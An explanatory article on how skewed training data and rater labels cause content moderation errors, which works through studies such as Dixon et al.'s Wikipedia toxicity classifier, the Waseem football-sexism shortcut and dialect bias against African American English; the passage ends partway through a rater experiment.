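# Tracing content moderation errors to skewed training data

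## How a moderation model learns, and what counts as an error

Content moderation means finding posts that break a website's rules and removing them, hiding them or adding a warning. Large platforms do much of this with software. Early tools included keyword blacklists, spam filters and hash matching, which recognises copies of known images. In 2017 Facebook still described its use of AI against extremist content as "fairly recent". In 2020 the pandemic reduced the human moderation workforce as social media use rose, and platforms relied more on automation. The digital rights group EFF, which recounted this history in July 2026, calls automated moderation the new norm. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said in June 2026 that AI did half of its content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

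A moderation model scores or labels posts by whether they break a rule. Every such model flags some harmless posts (false positives) and passes some harmful ones (false negatives). Sometimes these errors cluster on a topic, a social group or a dialect. One suspected cause is skewed training data, meaning examples whose selection or labels differ systematically from the posts and judgements the model should reflect. Testing for this cause requires some knowledge of how these models are trained.

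### From a written rule to a removed post

If someone posts "I am a gay man" in a discussion that a moderation model screens, what happens to the post depends on choices that other people made months or years earlier.

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that Jigsaw, a Google unit, built for the pages where Wikipedia editors talk to each other. People wrote a rule that defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably make people leave the discussion. They also chose a sample of 127,820 comments, and human raters labelled each one toxic or non-toxic.

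A platform would normally expand its rule into detailed guidelines for the raters. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) notes that raters disagree about the same post, and that relabeling old data is often impractical when a company revises its guidelines. A training set can therefore mix labels from several versions of a rule.

During training, the model turns the words of a comment into a score between 0 and 1, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The training program compares each score with the human label and adjusts the weights to bring the score a little closer to the label. After many rounds, most comments labeled toxic score high. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. The model can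 learn any pattern that predicts the labels, including a bad one. For example, the first classifiers trained on the Wikipedia comments gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score.

A score leads to a decision only once someone sets a threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, a post at 0.83 counts as a violation and a post at 0.78 does not. Separate software may then choose the action. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a process in which a model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and an enforcement system deletes the post, demotes it (shows it to fewer people) or sends it to a human reviewer. The reviewers' decisions then become training data for the model.

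The action a site takes on a bad score also determines who is harmed. Dixon and colleagues imagine a model that scores every comment containing "gay" above the threshold. On a site that deletes such comments, people can hardly discuss any subject that involves the word. On a site that holds all comments for review and starts with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" appear sooner and other commenters wait longer. If the site publishes comments in batches, the skewed scores may disadvantage nobody. Dixon and colleagues therefore call the pattern in the scores "unintended bias" and use "fairness" only for the effect on people.

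### Models that read the policy

A newer kind of moderation model is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, that receives the written policy and the post together in its prompt. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) mentions that Meta has begun testing moderation tools built on language models. In the notation of *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), such a model computes

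P_θ(y = 1 | I, P, C)

where I is the task instruction, P the policy, C the content, θ the model's weights, and y = 1 means a violation. The result is again a score, so what holds for thresholds holds here too.

When a model reads the policy in its prompt, a platform can change a rule by editing the text, without a new labelled dataset for each revision. But the model still has the associations it learned in training. During pretraining, a language model practises predicting the next word across a vast amount of web text, and Palla and colleagues explain that this teaches it to associate words with their typical contexts. If the web mentions a group mostly in hostile contexts, some of that association may well carry over into moderation. In safety training, OpenAI also teaches its main reasoning models the company's own safety policies directly, and those may draw lines in different places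 from the platform's policy. Policy-reading models can also still depend on human labels. OpenAI started the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, its open policy-reading model, by rewarding a model for matching the judgements of human experts.

It is unclear how firmly the policy text controls a model's decisions. A vague policy lets a model fall back on general cultural associations, and *CoPE* (2025) describes the same weakness in a model that learned from contradictory labels. Palla and colleagues warn that switching a policy from paragraphs to bullet points can change the output, and *Case as Judge* (2026) likewise says that small changes in a policy's wording can flip the decision on an unchanged post. In *Bending the Rules* (2026), Keydar, Mor and colleagues see a critical gap between platforms' written rules and AI enforcement of them.

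OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives a rough measure of the difficulty. OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%. This test is stricter than scoring each policy separately, so the figure does not show the model's accuracy on a single policy. A bigger problem for tracing errors is that the model's written reasoning can contain language that does not reflect the policy in its prompt, so its stated reason for flagging a post is at best a clue to why it did so.

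Many systems combine the two kinds of model. In some domains, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers over everything and has the language model examine only what they flag, partly to reduce computing costs. If the classifiers miss a post, the language model never checks it against the policy. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform the language model that reads the policy. ECNL's *Algorithmic gatekeepers* observes that most platforms use a ready-made language model from another developer. A bad association in one model could therefore affect many sites at once.

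### Error rates, overall and per group

The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of harmless posts that a model flags, divided by the number of all harmless posts. The false negative rate (FNR) is the number of harmful posts that it fails to flag, divided by the number of all harmful posts. Platforms often publish a different measure, such as the share of removals that were mistakes. Meta estimates in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. If a platform removes 10,000 posts in a day and 1,000 of them are harmless, one removal in ten is a mistake. But if users wrote a million harmless posts that day, the false positive rate is only 0.1%.

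To look for a pattern, researchers compute the same rates for each group separately. Dixon and colleagues did this with sentence templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything". They filled the gap with one identity term after another, an identity term being a word that names a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Because the rest of the sentence stays fixed, a difference in score can come only from the term. They then summed up the spread in one number, the false positive equality difference:

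Σ over terms t of |FPR − FPR_t|

FPR is the rate over the whole test set and FPR_t the rate over the sentences that contain term t. Here is the sum for three terms, with invented numbers:

| Term | Harmless sentences | Flagged | FPR_t | Distance from overall FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Muslim | 100 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Canadian | 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| All three | 300 | 45 | 0.15 | Sum: 0.30 |

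A sum of zero means that the model treats all the terms alike, but not that the model is good, since one that flags every harmless sentence also gets zero. The sum grows with the length of the list, so two models can be compared only on the same list of terms. Unusually low rates add to the sum just as unusually high ones do, so a reader has to check the individual rates to see who is worse off. An analogous sum exists for false negatives.

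Both sums depend on the threshold. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure that does not depend on it. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means the model scores every harmful post above every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than random scoring.

A model can have a good AUC within each group and still have a large bias between groups. Suppose harmless comments about one group score around 0.6 and harmful ones around 0.9, while comments about everyone else score around 0.1 and 0.5. The ordering is perfect within each group, but a harmless comment about the first group scores higher than a harmful comment about anyone else, so no single threshold can separate harmful from harmless comments across both groups. Dixon and colleagues simulated a milder case with comments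 containing "tall", "average" and "short". The AUC was 0.93 within each set and 0.79 when they pooled the three.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports unintended bias in an early version of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity scorer. On template sentences containing "gay", the model separated toxic from harmless sentences with an AUC of 0.98. The AUC dropped to 0.57 when harmless "gay" sentences were compared with toxic sentences containing other terms. The same comparison for "homosexual" gave 0.43, which means the harmless sentence got the higher toxicity score more often than not.

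### Errors and reference judgements

Calculating any of these rates requires somebody to know which posts are harmful. That person's verdict is the reference judgement, and without one there is no error to trace. Borkan and colleagues admit that reliable test labels are a significant assumption and that it fails in some uses. If the same sort of raters label both the training posts and the test posts, the test won't reveal a prejudice they share, because the model reproduces it and the test counts the result as correct.

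Whether a moderation decision counts as an error can change on review, as a case from the war in Gaza shows. Meta's automated systems removed a post about Al-Shifa Hospital under the rule on violent and graphic content, and the user's appeal to Meta failed. After the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's decisions, took up the case, Meta restored the post behind a warning screen. The Board held that the removal had violated Meta's own policy. It accepted the warning screen but objected to Meta's demotion of the post, which kept it out of recommendations. An engineer who pulled the records just after the failed appeal would have labeled the removal correct. Whether the demotion was an error depends on whether one accepts Meta's judgment or the Board's.

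A disputed rule can look like a faulty model. For example, a platform might ban all footage of dead bodies, and its model might remove such footage posted by a journalist in a war zone. The journalist may have an excellent case against the rule, but better training labels would not prevent the removal, because accurate labels under that rule also mark the footage for removal.

The same question applies to claims about accuracy. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying it. In November 2026, Meta said that its newest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees had told the Guardian that the systems often took down posts that should have stayed up and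 struggled with nuance, particularly outside English. Both accounts could be true, because average accuracy can improve while accuracy in one language gets worse, and the employees may be judging mistakes against a different reference from the one in Meta's tests.

### The chain from an error back to a decision

Someone who blames skewed training data for an error has to connect the error to the feature of the post that the model relied on, the training examples that taught the model to rely on it, and the human decision that produced those examples.

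Giving "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score is an error because any sensible reading of the rule would allow the post. The score might come from the word "gay" or from the post's length, since toxic comments on Wikipedia tended to be short. If it comes from the word, the training examples responsible would be comments that contained "gay" and were labeled toxic. Sampling comments from heated arguments could have produced those examples. That would be selection skew, a distortion in how posts were chosen for the training set. Or the instructions could have led raters to treat the word itself as offensive, which would be label skew, a distortion in how people judged the posts.

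Each link needs its own evidence. Proving that a word raised the score does not show which examples gave the word its weight. Finding many such examples does not prove that anyone chose or labelled them badly, since people on that site may really use the word that way. The last link matters most for repair, because relabelling can correct skewed labels but does not help when the sample contains hardly any ordinary uses of the word. With a prompted language model, the third link may lead to pretraining text that the platform has never held.

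### Rival causes

The same pattern of errors can arise with no fault in the training data, or with a fault that explains only part of the pattern, so five other causes need checking.

- The rule. If careful people who apply the written rule also remove the posts, the rule is producing the pattern. With a prompted model the exact wording and layout belong on the list of suspects too.
- The threshold. After the attacks of 7 October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence its classifiers needed before they removed content from Israel and Gaza, as the Oversight Board reported that December. Removals can then rise around one conflict while every score stays the same. The two explanations can also combine, because a lower threshold exposes harmless posts that a skewed model had already scored too high. Looking at the scores as well as the removals helps to separate them.
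- Human reviewers. The model may have had no part in the final decision. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) assigns to people the posts that the technology misses or cannot settle. Their mistakes can later become training labels, so a reviewer's error this year may be label skew next year.
- User reports. At Meta, both software and people handle the posts that users report. If hostile users report one group's posts en masse, that group loses more harmless posts even when the error rate is identical for everyone. At a false positive rate of 2%, a check of 10,000 harmless posts produces 200 wrongful flags, and a check of 1,000 produces 20.
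- The model's design. Meta gives the example of a misleading image and a near-identical one in which two small word changes make the headline accurate. Software that looks for close copies can remove both, however well people labelled the original. Often design and data act together. Dixon and colleagues attributed the Wikipedia classifier's trouble with "gay" to the size of the dataset and the training method as well as to the surplus of toxic examples.

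## Skewed selection: which posts enter the training set

Selection skew is a systematic mismatch between the posts in a training set and the posts the model will later judge. It can mislead a model even when every label is correct. For example, if the only training comments that mention wheelchairs are insults, the model has no harmless examples to learn from.

### Why dataset builders search for abuse

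Drawing posts at random would avoid most of the problem, but abuse is so rare that few teams can label enough posts to find the examples they need. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. To collect 5,000 abusive tweets by random sampling, a team would have to label about 170,000 tweets at the higher rate and 5 million at the lower.

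For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) took a random sample of 240,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three people label each tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful. The 20,000 tweets from Kenya included 31 hateful ones, which is barely enough to test a model and far too few to train one.

Most builders of hate speech datasets go looking for abuse. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 of these datasets. Builders used keywords or hashtags for 73 of them, collected posts sent to pages or accounts that attract abuse for 26, and collected posts by particular users for 25. Some combined several methods.

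A search changes what each word predicts. For posts that contain a word w:

odds of harm in the training set = odds of harm on the site × (share of harmful posts collected ÷ share of harmless posts collected)

Suppose 5% of tweets about football are abusive. If a search picks up abusive football tweets 40 times as readily as harmless ones, it collects 200 abusive tweets for every 95 harmless ones, so 68% of the football tweets in the training set are abusive. Searches favour some subjects over others, so this factor varies from word to word, and no single threshold can correct for the variation. If the factor were 40 for every word, the model's scores would be too high everywhere, and a higher threshold could largely correct them.

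### "Gay" in the Wikipedia comments

In a classic demonstration from 2017, Dixon and colleagues investigated why their classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. They counted identity terms in the 127,820 training comments and found that "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall.

Those two figures are enough to estimate how often a comment with "gay" was toxic. In the test set, drawn from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. At that rate, 100,000 comments include 9,600 toxic ones, of which 3%, or 288, contain "gay". Among all 100,000 comments, 500 contain the word. So about 58% of the comments with "gay" are toxic (288 out of 500). The same calculation for other terms gives:

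| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Estimated toxic share among comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The last column is rough, especially for the rarer terms, because the published frequencies are rounded. Still, it is easy to see why the classifier would rate "I am a gay man" as toxic. The other words are common and give little evidence either way, and short comments like this one were more often toxic. "Gay" is therefore almost the only evidence, and in the training data it was associated with toxicity. The classifier was of a type that can learn from context, but by the same arithmetic it had only about 270 harmless comments containing "gay" to learn from.

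Dixon and colleagues then added harmless text containing the terms with the most lopsided counts, until the toxic share for each term matched that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for each range of comment lengths, adding 4,620 passages in total. Harmless comments with these terms were too scarce to collect, so the team used text from Wikipedia articles. As a check, they labelled 1,000 items and found 99.5% of them harmless.

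Adding text might improve a model whatever the text contains, so the team trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen additions from Wikipedia articles. They also trained each version ten times, because training involves chance and two runs on the same data can give different models.

| Version | AUC on ordinary comments | AUC on identity-term sentences | Change in the false positive equality difference |
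|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.960 | 0.952 | – |
| Random additions | 0.957 | 0.946 | 5% higher |
| Harmless passages with the terms | 0.959 | 0.960 | 29% lower |

AUC rose only slightly, but the false positive rates changed more clearly, becoming more even across the terms. The random additions brought no such improvement, so the content of the added text must have mattered, and the original mix of examples caused at least part of the error. Most of the unevenness remained, and the difference in writing between articles and comments may have limited the effect.

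The experiment does not explain why "gay" was so common in the toxic comments. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) reports that an extended version of this dataset combined random comments with comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked. The blocked users' comments may have raised the count, or the association may have been true of the site, though unwelcome.

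### "Football" as a sign of sexism

Two years later, Wiegand and colleagues showed that the problem extends well beyond identity terms. They compared six English datasets. Three started with a random sample and added posts that were likely to be abusive, while the other three started with topics or search words that tend to attract abuse.

The most widely used of the six datasets was in the topic-led group. Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published it in 2016, with about 16,000 tweets that they labelled racist, sexist or neither. Their search brought in many tweets about women as football commentators, and a large share of these were sexist.

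Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in each dataset by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio of a word's frequency in abusive posts to its frequency in all posts. (For "gay" in the Wikipedia comments, the ratio is 3% ÷ 0.5%, or 6.) Swear words and slurs topped the ranking in a Twitter dataset that was close to a random sample, but in the Waseem dataset the top four words were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". The other topic-led datasets had similar oddities. In one, "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the best predictors of abuse because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media, and almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. In another, common Arabic first names predicted abuse.

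To test how such a ranking affects ordinary posts, the team trained a classifier on the Waseem dataset and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football and sport. It flagged 70% of them, but the researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were abusive. Even if the classifier caught every abusive tweet, it also flagged at least 325 of about 475 harmless ones, a false positive rate of about 68%.

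On its own dataset the same kind of classifier looked good. Its F1 score was 80.5 out of 100. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged posts that are harmful, with recall (R), the share of harmful posts that the model flags:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The team computed the score separately for abusive and harmless posts and averaged the two. When they deleted 25 topic words such as "football" and "announcer", about 0.2% of the vocabulary, the score fell to 74.7. Deleting instead the 17 search words that Waseem and Hovy had used to find the tweets lowered it to 76.3. Several points of the classifier's score had come from words that are weak signs of abuse outside this dataset.

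A model could also do well on this dataset by recognising individual authors' styles and favourite subjects, because two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones. Other researchers had proposed two systems that used information about a tweet's author, and had evaluated both only on this dataset.

Finally, the team trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on the other five. The one trained on the Waseem data scored between 53 and 62. It scored 61 on the near-random Twitter dataset, although both sets consist of tweets. By contrast, classifiers trained on the near-random Twitter set and on a large Wikipedia set lost only about three points when tested on each other's data, despite the change of website. This fits the idea that topic-led selection caused the low scores, but different labelling rules also contribute.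 Waseem and Hovy labelled only racism and sexism, so a general insult could count as "neither" in their data and as abuse in another set. The football test is better evidence because it isolates the suspected words and the errors appear there.

### How much depends on the sampling method

The six datasets also came from different websites, so a difference between two of them might have nothing to do with how anyone chose the posts. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, removed this confusion by applying both methods to the same source. They took a large set of Wikipedia comments and an even larger one from Civil Comments, a platform for comments on news. From each they drew three samples of 20,000 posts at random and three with topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism". Here is the average F1 on the abusive posts alone:

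| Source | Random samples | Topic-word samples |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 65.6 | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | 33.7 | 28.9 |

Topic sampling lowered the score on both sites, but Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text affects results more than the sampling strategy does. Topic words also did not reliably produce more abuse. The abusive share fell from 9.5% to 6.2% in the Wikipedia samples but rose from 8.1% to 9.3% at Civil Comments. The breadth of the topic mattered too, since samples built on the single word "Trump" gave an F1 of 38.9, better than either of the other methods on that site.

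That is a fair correction to any claim that the sampling method alone decides how well a classifier scores, but it doesn't refute the football result. Razo and Kübler tested each model on posts gathered the same way as its training posts, where a false shortcut still works. They measured how hard the posts were to classify, while the football test measured what happened to ordinary posts about football.

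Similar patterns still appear in classifiers built on large language models. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) describes a classifier that tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people and miss hateful tweets in discussions of the American right. The data was heavily skewed towards racism against Black people. Selection skew is a plausible cause, but the paper does not trace the errors to particular training examples.

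### Harmless examples can be skewed too

A model can also learn too narrow an idea of what harmless posts look like. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko sorted about 160,000 Wikipedia comments into 20 topics with software that groups texts by the words they share. Eleven topics, such as editing, sources and deleted pages, concerned Wikipedia itself. They contained 54% of all the comments and 58% of the harmless ones.

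The researchers then trained classifiers on one group of topics at a time and tested them on tweets, keeping the numbers of toxic and harmless examples the same across groups. The classifier trained only on Wikipedia-specific topics flagged far more harmless tweets than the others. It had learned to associate harmless comments with editing an encyclopedia, so it flagged harmless tweets about other subjects. When a classifier wrongly flags a post, a search for toxic training examples on the same subject may therefore find nothing, because the error can come from a lack of harmless examples on that subject.

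Removing the harmless Wikipedia-specific comments from the full training set improved accuracy on every class of tweets, from 96% to 97% on harmless tweets, from 62% to 67% on hateful tweets, and from 35% to 40% on racist tweets. The score on Wikipedia's own comments stayed the same. The gains are modest, but the researchers had checked two simpler explanations for them. Changing the ratio of toxic to harmless comments improved one kind of accuracy at the expense of the other, and tripling the amount of data at a fixed ratio made no difference.

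### Languages, targets and veiled abuse that the data lack

Some skew arises because nobody collected certain posts. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 492 datasets published up to March 2022. Of these, 61% were in English and only one was in Malay. In the later review by Wang and colleagues, English still dominated and its share had not declined.

Training data in one language can help with another, but only to a degree. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained a language model separately on hate speech in each of 14 languages and tested every version on all 14. On German, the version trained on English had an F1 of 69, compared with 90 for the one trained on German. On Arabic, the version trained on Chinese scored 38, compared with 91 for the one trained on Arabic.

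Adding more languages to the training set is the obvious remedy, and it sometimes made things worse:

| Test language | Trained on that language | All 14 languages, all data | All 14 languages, 2,000 posts each | Group of languages that transfer well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |

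The Persian training set held only 2,060 posts, so the version with 2,000 posts per language included nearly all of them and still lost 13 points. A shortage of Persian examples cannot explain that loss, so the other languages' data must have interfered. Bokaei and colleagues found that pooling all the data also hurt two other language models. They chose the groups in the last column from their own transfer results, so those gains partly confirm what they had already seen. The datasets also differ in year, website and definition of hate, so some of the gap between two languages comes from differences between their datasets.

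Training sets can also lack hate against particular groups. In the datasets that Yu and colleagues reviewed, race, gender and religion were the usual targets, while class, disability and age were rare. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) links classifiers' poor recognition of ableist language to the lack of data on hate against disabled people. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022), Yoder, Ng and colleagues show how such a gap leads to false negatives. They built a separate training set for hate against each of ten groups, drawing all ten sets from the same four sources. A classifier often scored above 70 on hate against the group it had trained on and below 40 on hate against another.

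*HateDay* tested models that were publicly available in August 2024 on academic datasets and on random tweets. It measured average precision, which is high when a model ranks hateful posts above the rest. Average precision was 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of that drop is automatic, since average precision falls when hateful posts are rarer. A comparison across the twelve languages and countries is more informative. Models did better where the targets in academic datasets matched the targets of real hate (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data showed no significant relationship with performance. Political hate was more common in the random tweets than in the academic datasets in two-thirds of the twelve samples, and it was over-represented among the posts that models missed in ten of them. A correlation across twelve cases doesn't prove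 cause, but it suggests that a platform with a false negative problem should check which targets its data cover before buying more labels. The same check would be useful in cases such as Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew.

Veiled abuse is hard to collect because it contains no obvious word to search for. In the two largest near-random datasets that Wiegand and colleagues examined, about 76% of the abusive posts contained an openly abusive word. One way to find veiled abuse is to collect posts from people known for it. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes the Latent Hatred dataset as 21,480 tweets from the accounts of known hate groups, with 33% implicit hate and only 5% explicit. This method supplies more veiled abuse but brings back the risk that a model learns the habits and favorite subjects of a few authors.

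Human moderators may not fill the gap either. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) cites research in which moderators from outside the targeted groups often missed coded hate. Newer models still have trouble. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested purpose-built detectors, general language models and safety models, and found that systems that catch open hostility often miss the same view when someone presents it as a reasonable argument.

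### Training on past enforcement

Platforms can get labelled posts cheaply from their own moderation records, but which posts those records contain depends partly on what an earlier model flagged. Suppose users write 1,000 openly abusive posts and 1,000 veiled ones. The current model flags 90% of the open abuse and 20% of the veiled abuse, and reviewers confirm every flag. The records now hold 900 open and 200 veiled examples, so veiled abuse makes up only 18% of the recorded abuse, compared with half of the actual abuse. A model trained on these records may be even worse at recognising veiled abuse. If the platform also treats every unflagged post as harmless, 800 veiled posts enter the training set with the wrong label.

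Research on recommender systems, the software that chooses which items to show people, describes the same loop. Users can give feedback only on items that the system recommended. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that adding this feedback to the training data amplifies the existing skew, and that adding it to the test data distorts the evaluation. The second effect makes moderation errors harder to trace. If the test posts also come from past flags, they include few of the posts that the old model missed, so the new model can miss similar posts with little effect on its score.

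Public datasets can inherit such blind spots too. Wang and colleagues found seven datasets whose builders used scores from existing models, in some cases Perspective, to select posts. Nearly all of the datasets with millions of comments came from platforms and included the platforms' moderation decisions.

The Oversight Board (2024) warned that automation "amplifies human error" and named biases in training data as part of the problem. It based this judgement on its casework and did not measure the feedback loop. Measuring the loop is difficult because it requires labels for posts that the system never flagged. *CoPE* proposes feeding moderators' decisions and users' appeals into future versions of its policy-reading model. Appeals could correct some false positives if the people affected appeal, but they do much less for false negatives, because someone whose harmful post stays up has no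 reason to complain.

A random sample of all posts avoids the loop, because posts enter it regardless of any model's score. But a sample taken late misses posts the platform has already removed. *HateDay* drew its tweets from a collection made about ten minutes after posting, which left Twitter little time to delete any.

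## Skewed labels: who judged the posts, and by what rule

Labels are skewed when the people who judged the posts made systematic errors. A model trained on those labels learns the errors, even if the sample of posts is representative. For example, if raters regularly mistake a friendly greeting in some dialect for an insult, the model learns to flag the greeting.

Labels also vary for reasons unrelated to skew. Random noise comes from slips, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button, and it affects all kinds of posts alike. Careful raters can also understand a post in the same way but honestly disagree about how to judge it. Researchers call this human label variation, and it is common. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 4,554 online comments, each rated for offensiveness on a five-point scale by about 32 people. The raters were unanimous on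 only 0.5% of the comments.

### Why more raters do not cure a shared bias

Dataset builders usually ask several people about each post and keep the majority verdict. Whether this helps depends on the kind of error. Take two harmless posts. On one, each rater has a 20% chance of clicking "harmful" by accident. The other contains a dialect phrase that 60% of the available raters misread as an insult. This is the chance that the majority labels each post harmful:

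| Number of raters | Post with accidental slips | Post with a shared misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 10% | 65% |
| 5 | 6% | 68% |
| 11 | 1% | 75% |

Extra raters almost eliminate the accidental error but make the shared one more likely. If the team averages the verdicts instead of taking a vote, the result for the misread post settles near 60%, however many people it asks. High agreement among raters is therefore weak evidence that their labels are right.

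Finding a bias that raters share requires comparing their labels with judgements from outside the group, or having the same kind of raters label the posts again under different instructions. A small trusted set of such judgements can also help a model learn from biased labels, and data attribution can help locate the mislabelled posts.

### Men's labels and women's labels

Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, tested whether it matters who the raters are. They used 100,000 Wikipedia comments, each rated for toxicity by ten people. About 56% of the raters were men and 29% were women, and the rest gave another answer or none. For each comment that both men and women had rated, the team drew ten ratings at random, allowing repeats, and averaged them. They did this ten times with men's ratings, ten with women's and ten with a balanced mix, then trained a classifier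 on each of the 30 resulting sets.

The labels did differ. Women rated comments as slightly less toxic on average, and they agreed with one another a little less than men did. The classifiers differed much less:

| Classifiers trained on | Share caught of comments men judged toxic | Share caught of comments women judged toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Men's labels | 46% | 42% |
| Women's labels | 47% | 43% |

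Classifiers trained on men's labels and those trained on women's labels both missed more of what women judged toxic, and the ones trained on women's labels caught only one percentage point more of it. Binns and colleagues' figures show more false negatives by women's standards and similar results on harmless comments, although their text describes the gap as more false positives. Perhaps women's collective judgments were harder to predict because the women agreed less with one another. Classifiers trained on labels from both men and women caught more toxic comments on every test set.

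Rebalancing these raters by gender would have helped a platform little, though Binns and colleagues chose gender mainly because the data were available and did not aim to generalize about it. In *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) could not confirm a gender effect but found bias linked to raters' age, education and first language. Language could plausibly skew labels because raters can misunderstand a way of speaking they don't know.

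### Tweets in African American English

African American English (AAE) is a dialect spoken by many African Americans and some other people. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday." *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Jigsaw's Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, checked how widespread the problem was. They trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, which came from Waseem and Hovy, Waseem alone, Golbeck and colleagues, Founta and colleagues, and an earlier team that Davidson led. They then ran all five classifiers on tweets by two groups of users. A language model built from tweet locations and census data had identified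 one group's writing as typical of areas with many Black residents and the other's as typical of white areas.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | The two researchers, with an outside reviewer | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
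| Davidson's earlier team | Crowdworkers in the US | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and colleagues | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta and colleagues | Crowdworkers, 48% of them in Venezuela | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The activists' labels produced one of the larger ratios, so recruiting committed or expert raters does not guarantee a fairer model. However, these ratios are not error rates, because nobody had judged whether the tweets in the comparison were abusive. The ratios also mix label skew with selection skew. The dataset from Davidson's earlier team over-represented AAE because some of the search words for hate speech were common in that dialect.

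Sap and colleagues came closer to measuring errors. They trained classifiers on the two crowdworker datasets and tested them on held-out tweets with human labels. The classifier trained on the data from Davidson's earlier team flagged 46% of harmless AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of harmless white-aligned tweets. With the Founta data, the false positive rates for "abusive" were 26% and 4.5%. The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate overall on AAE tweets (94%) than on white-aligned ones (88%), probably because raters had labelled so many of the AAE tweets offensive that a model could score well by flagging nearly all of them.

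The original raters labelled the wrongly flagged tweets harmless, so labelling mistakes on those tweets cannot explain the flags. The classifier must have generalised from other tweets. Some of those may have had unfair labels, but the selection of tweets may have contributed too, since 77% of the whole dataset was labelled offensive.

### Telling raters about the dialect

To isolate the raters' effect on the labels, Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers rate the same 1,351 tweets from the two datasets under three sets of instructions, with five ratings per tweet under each. One group saw only the tweet, another saw the tweet and its likely dialect, and a third saw the tweet and the author's likely race. All three groups answered whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

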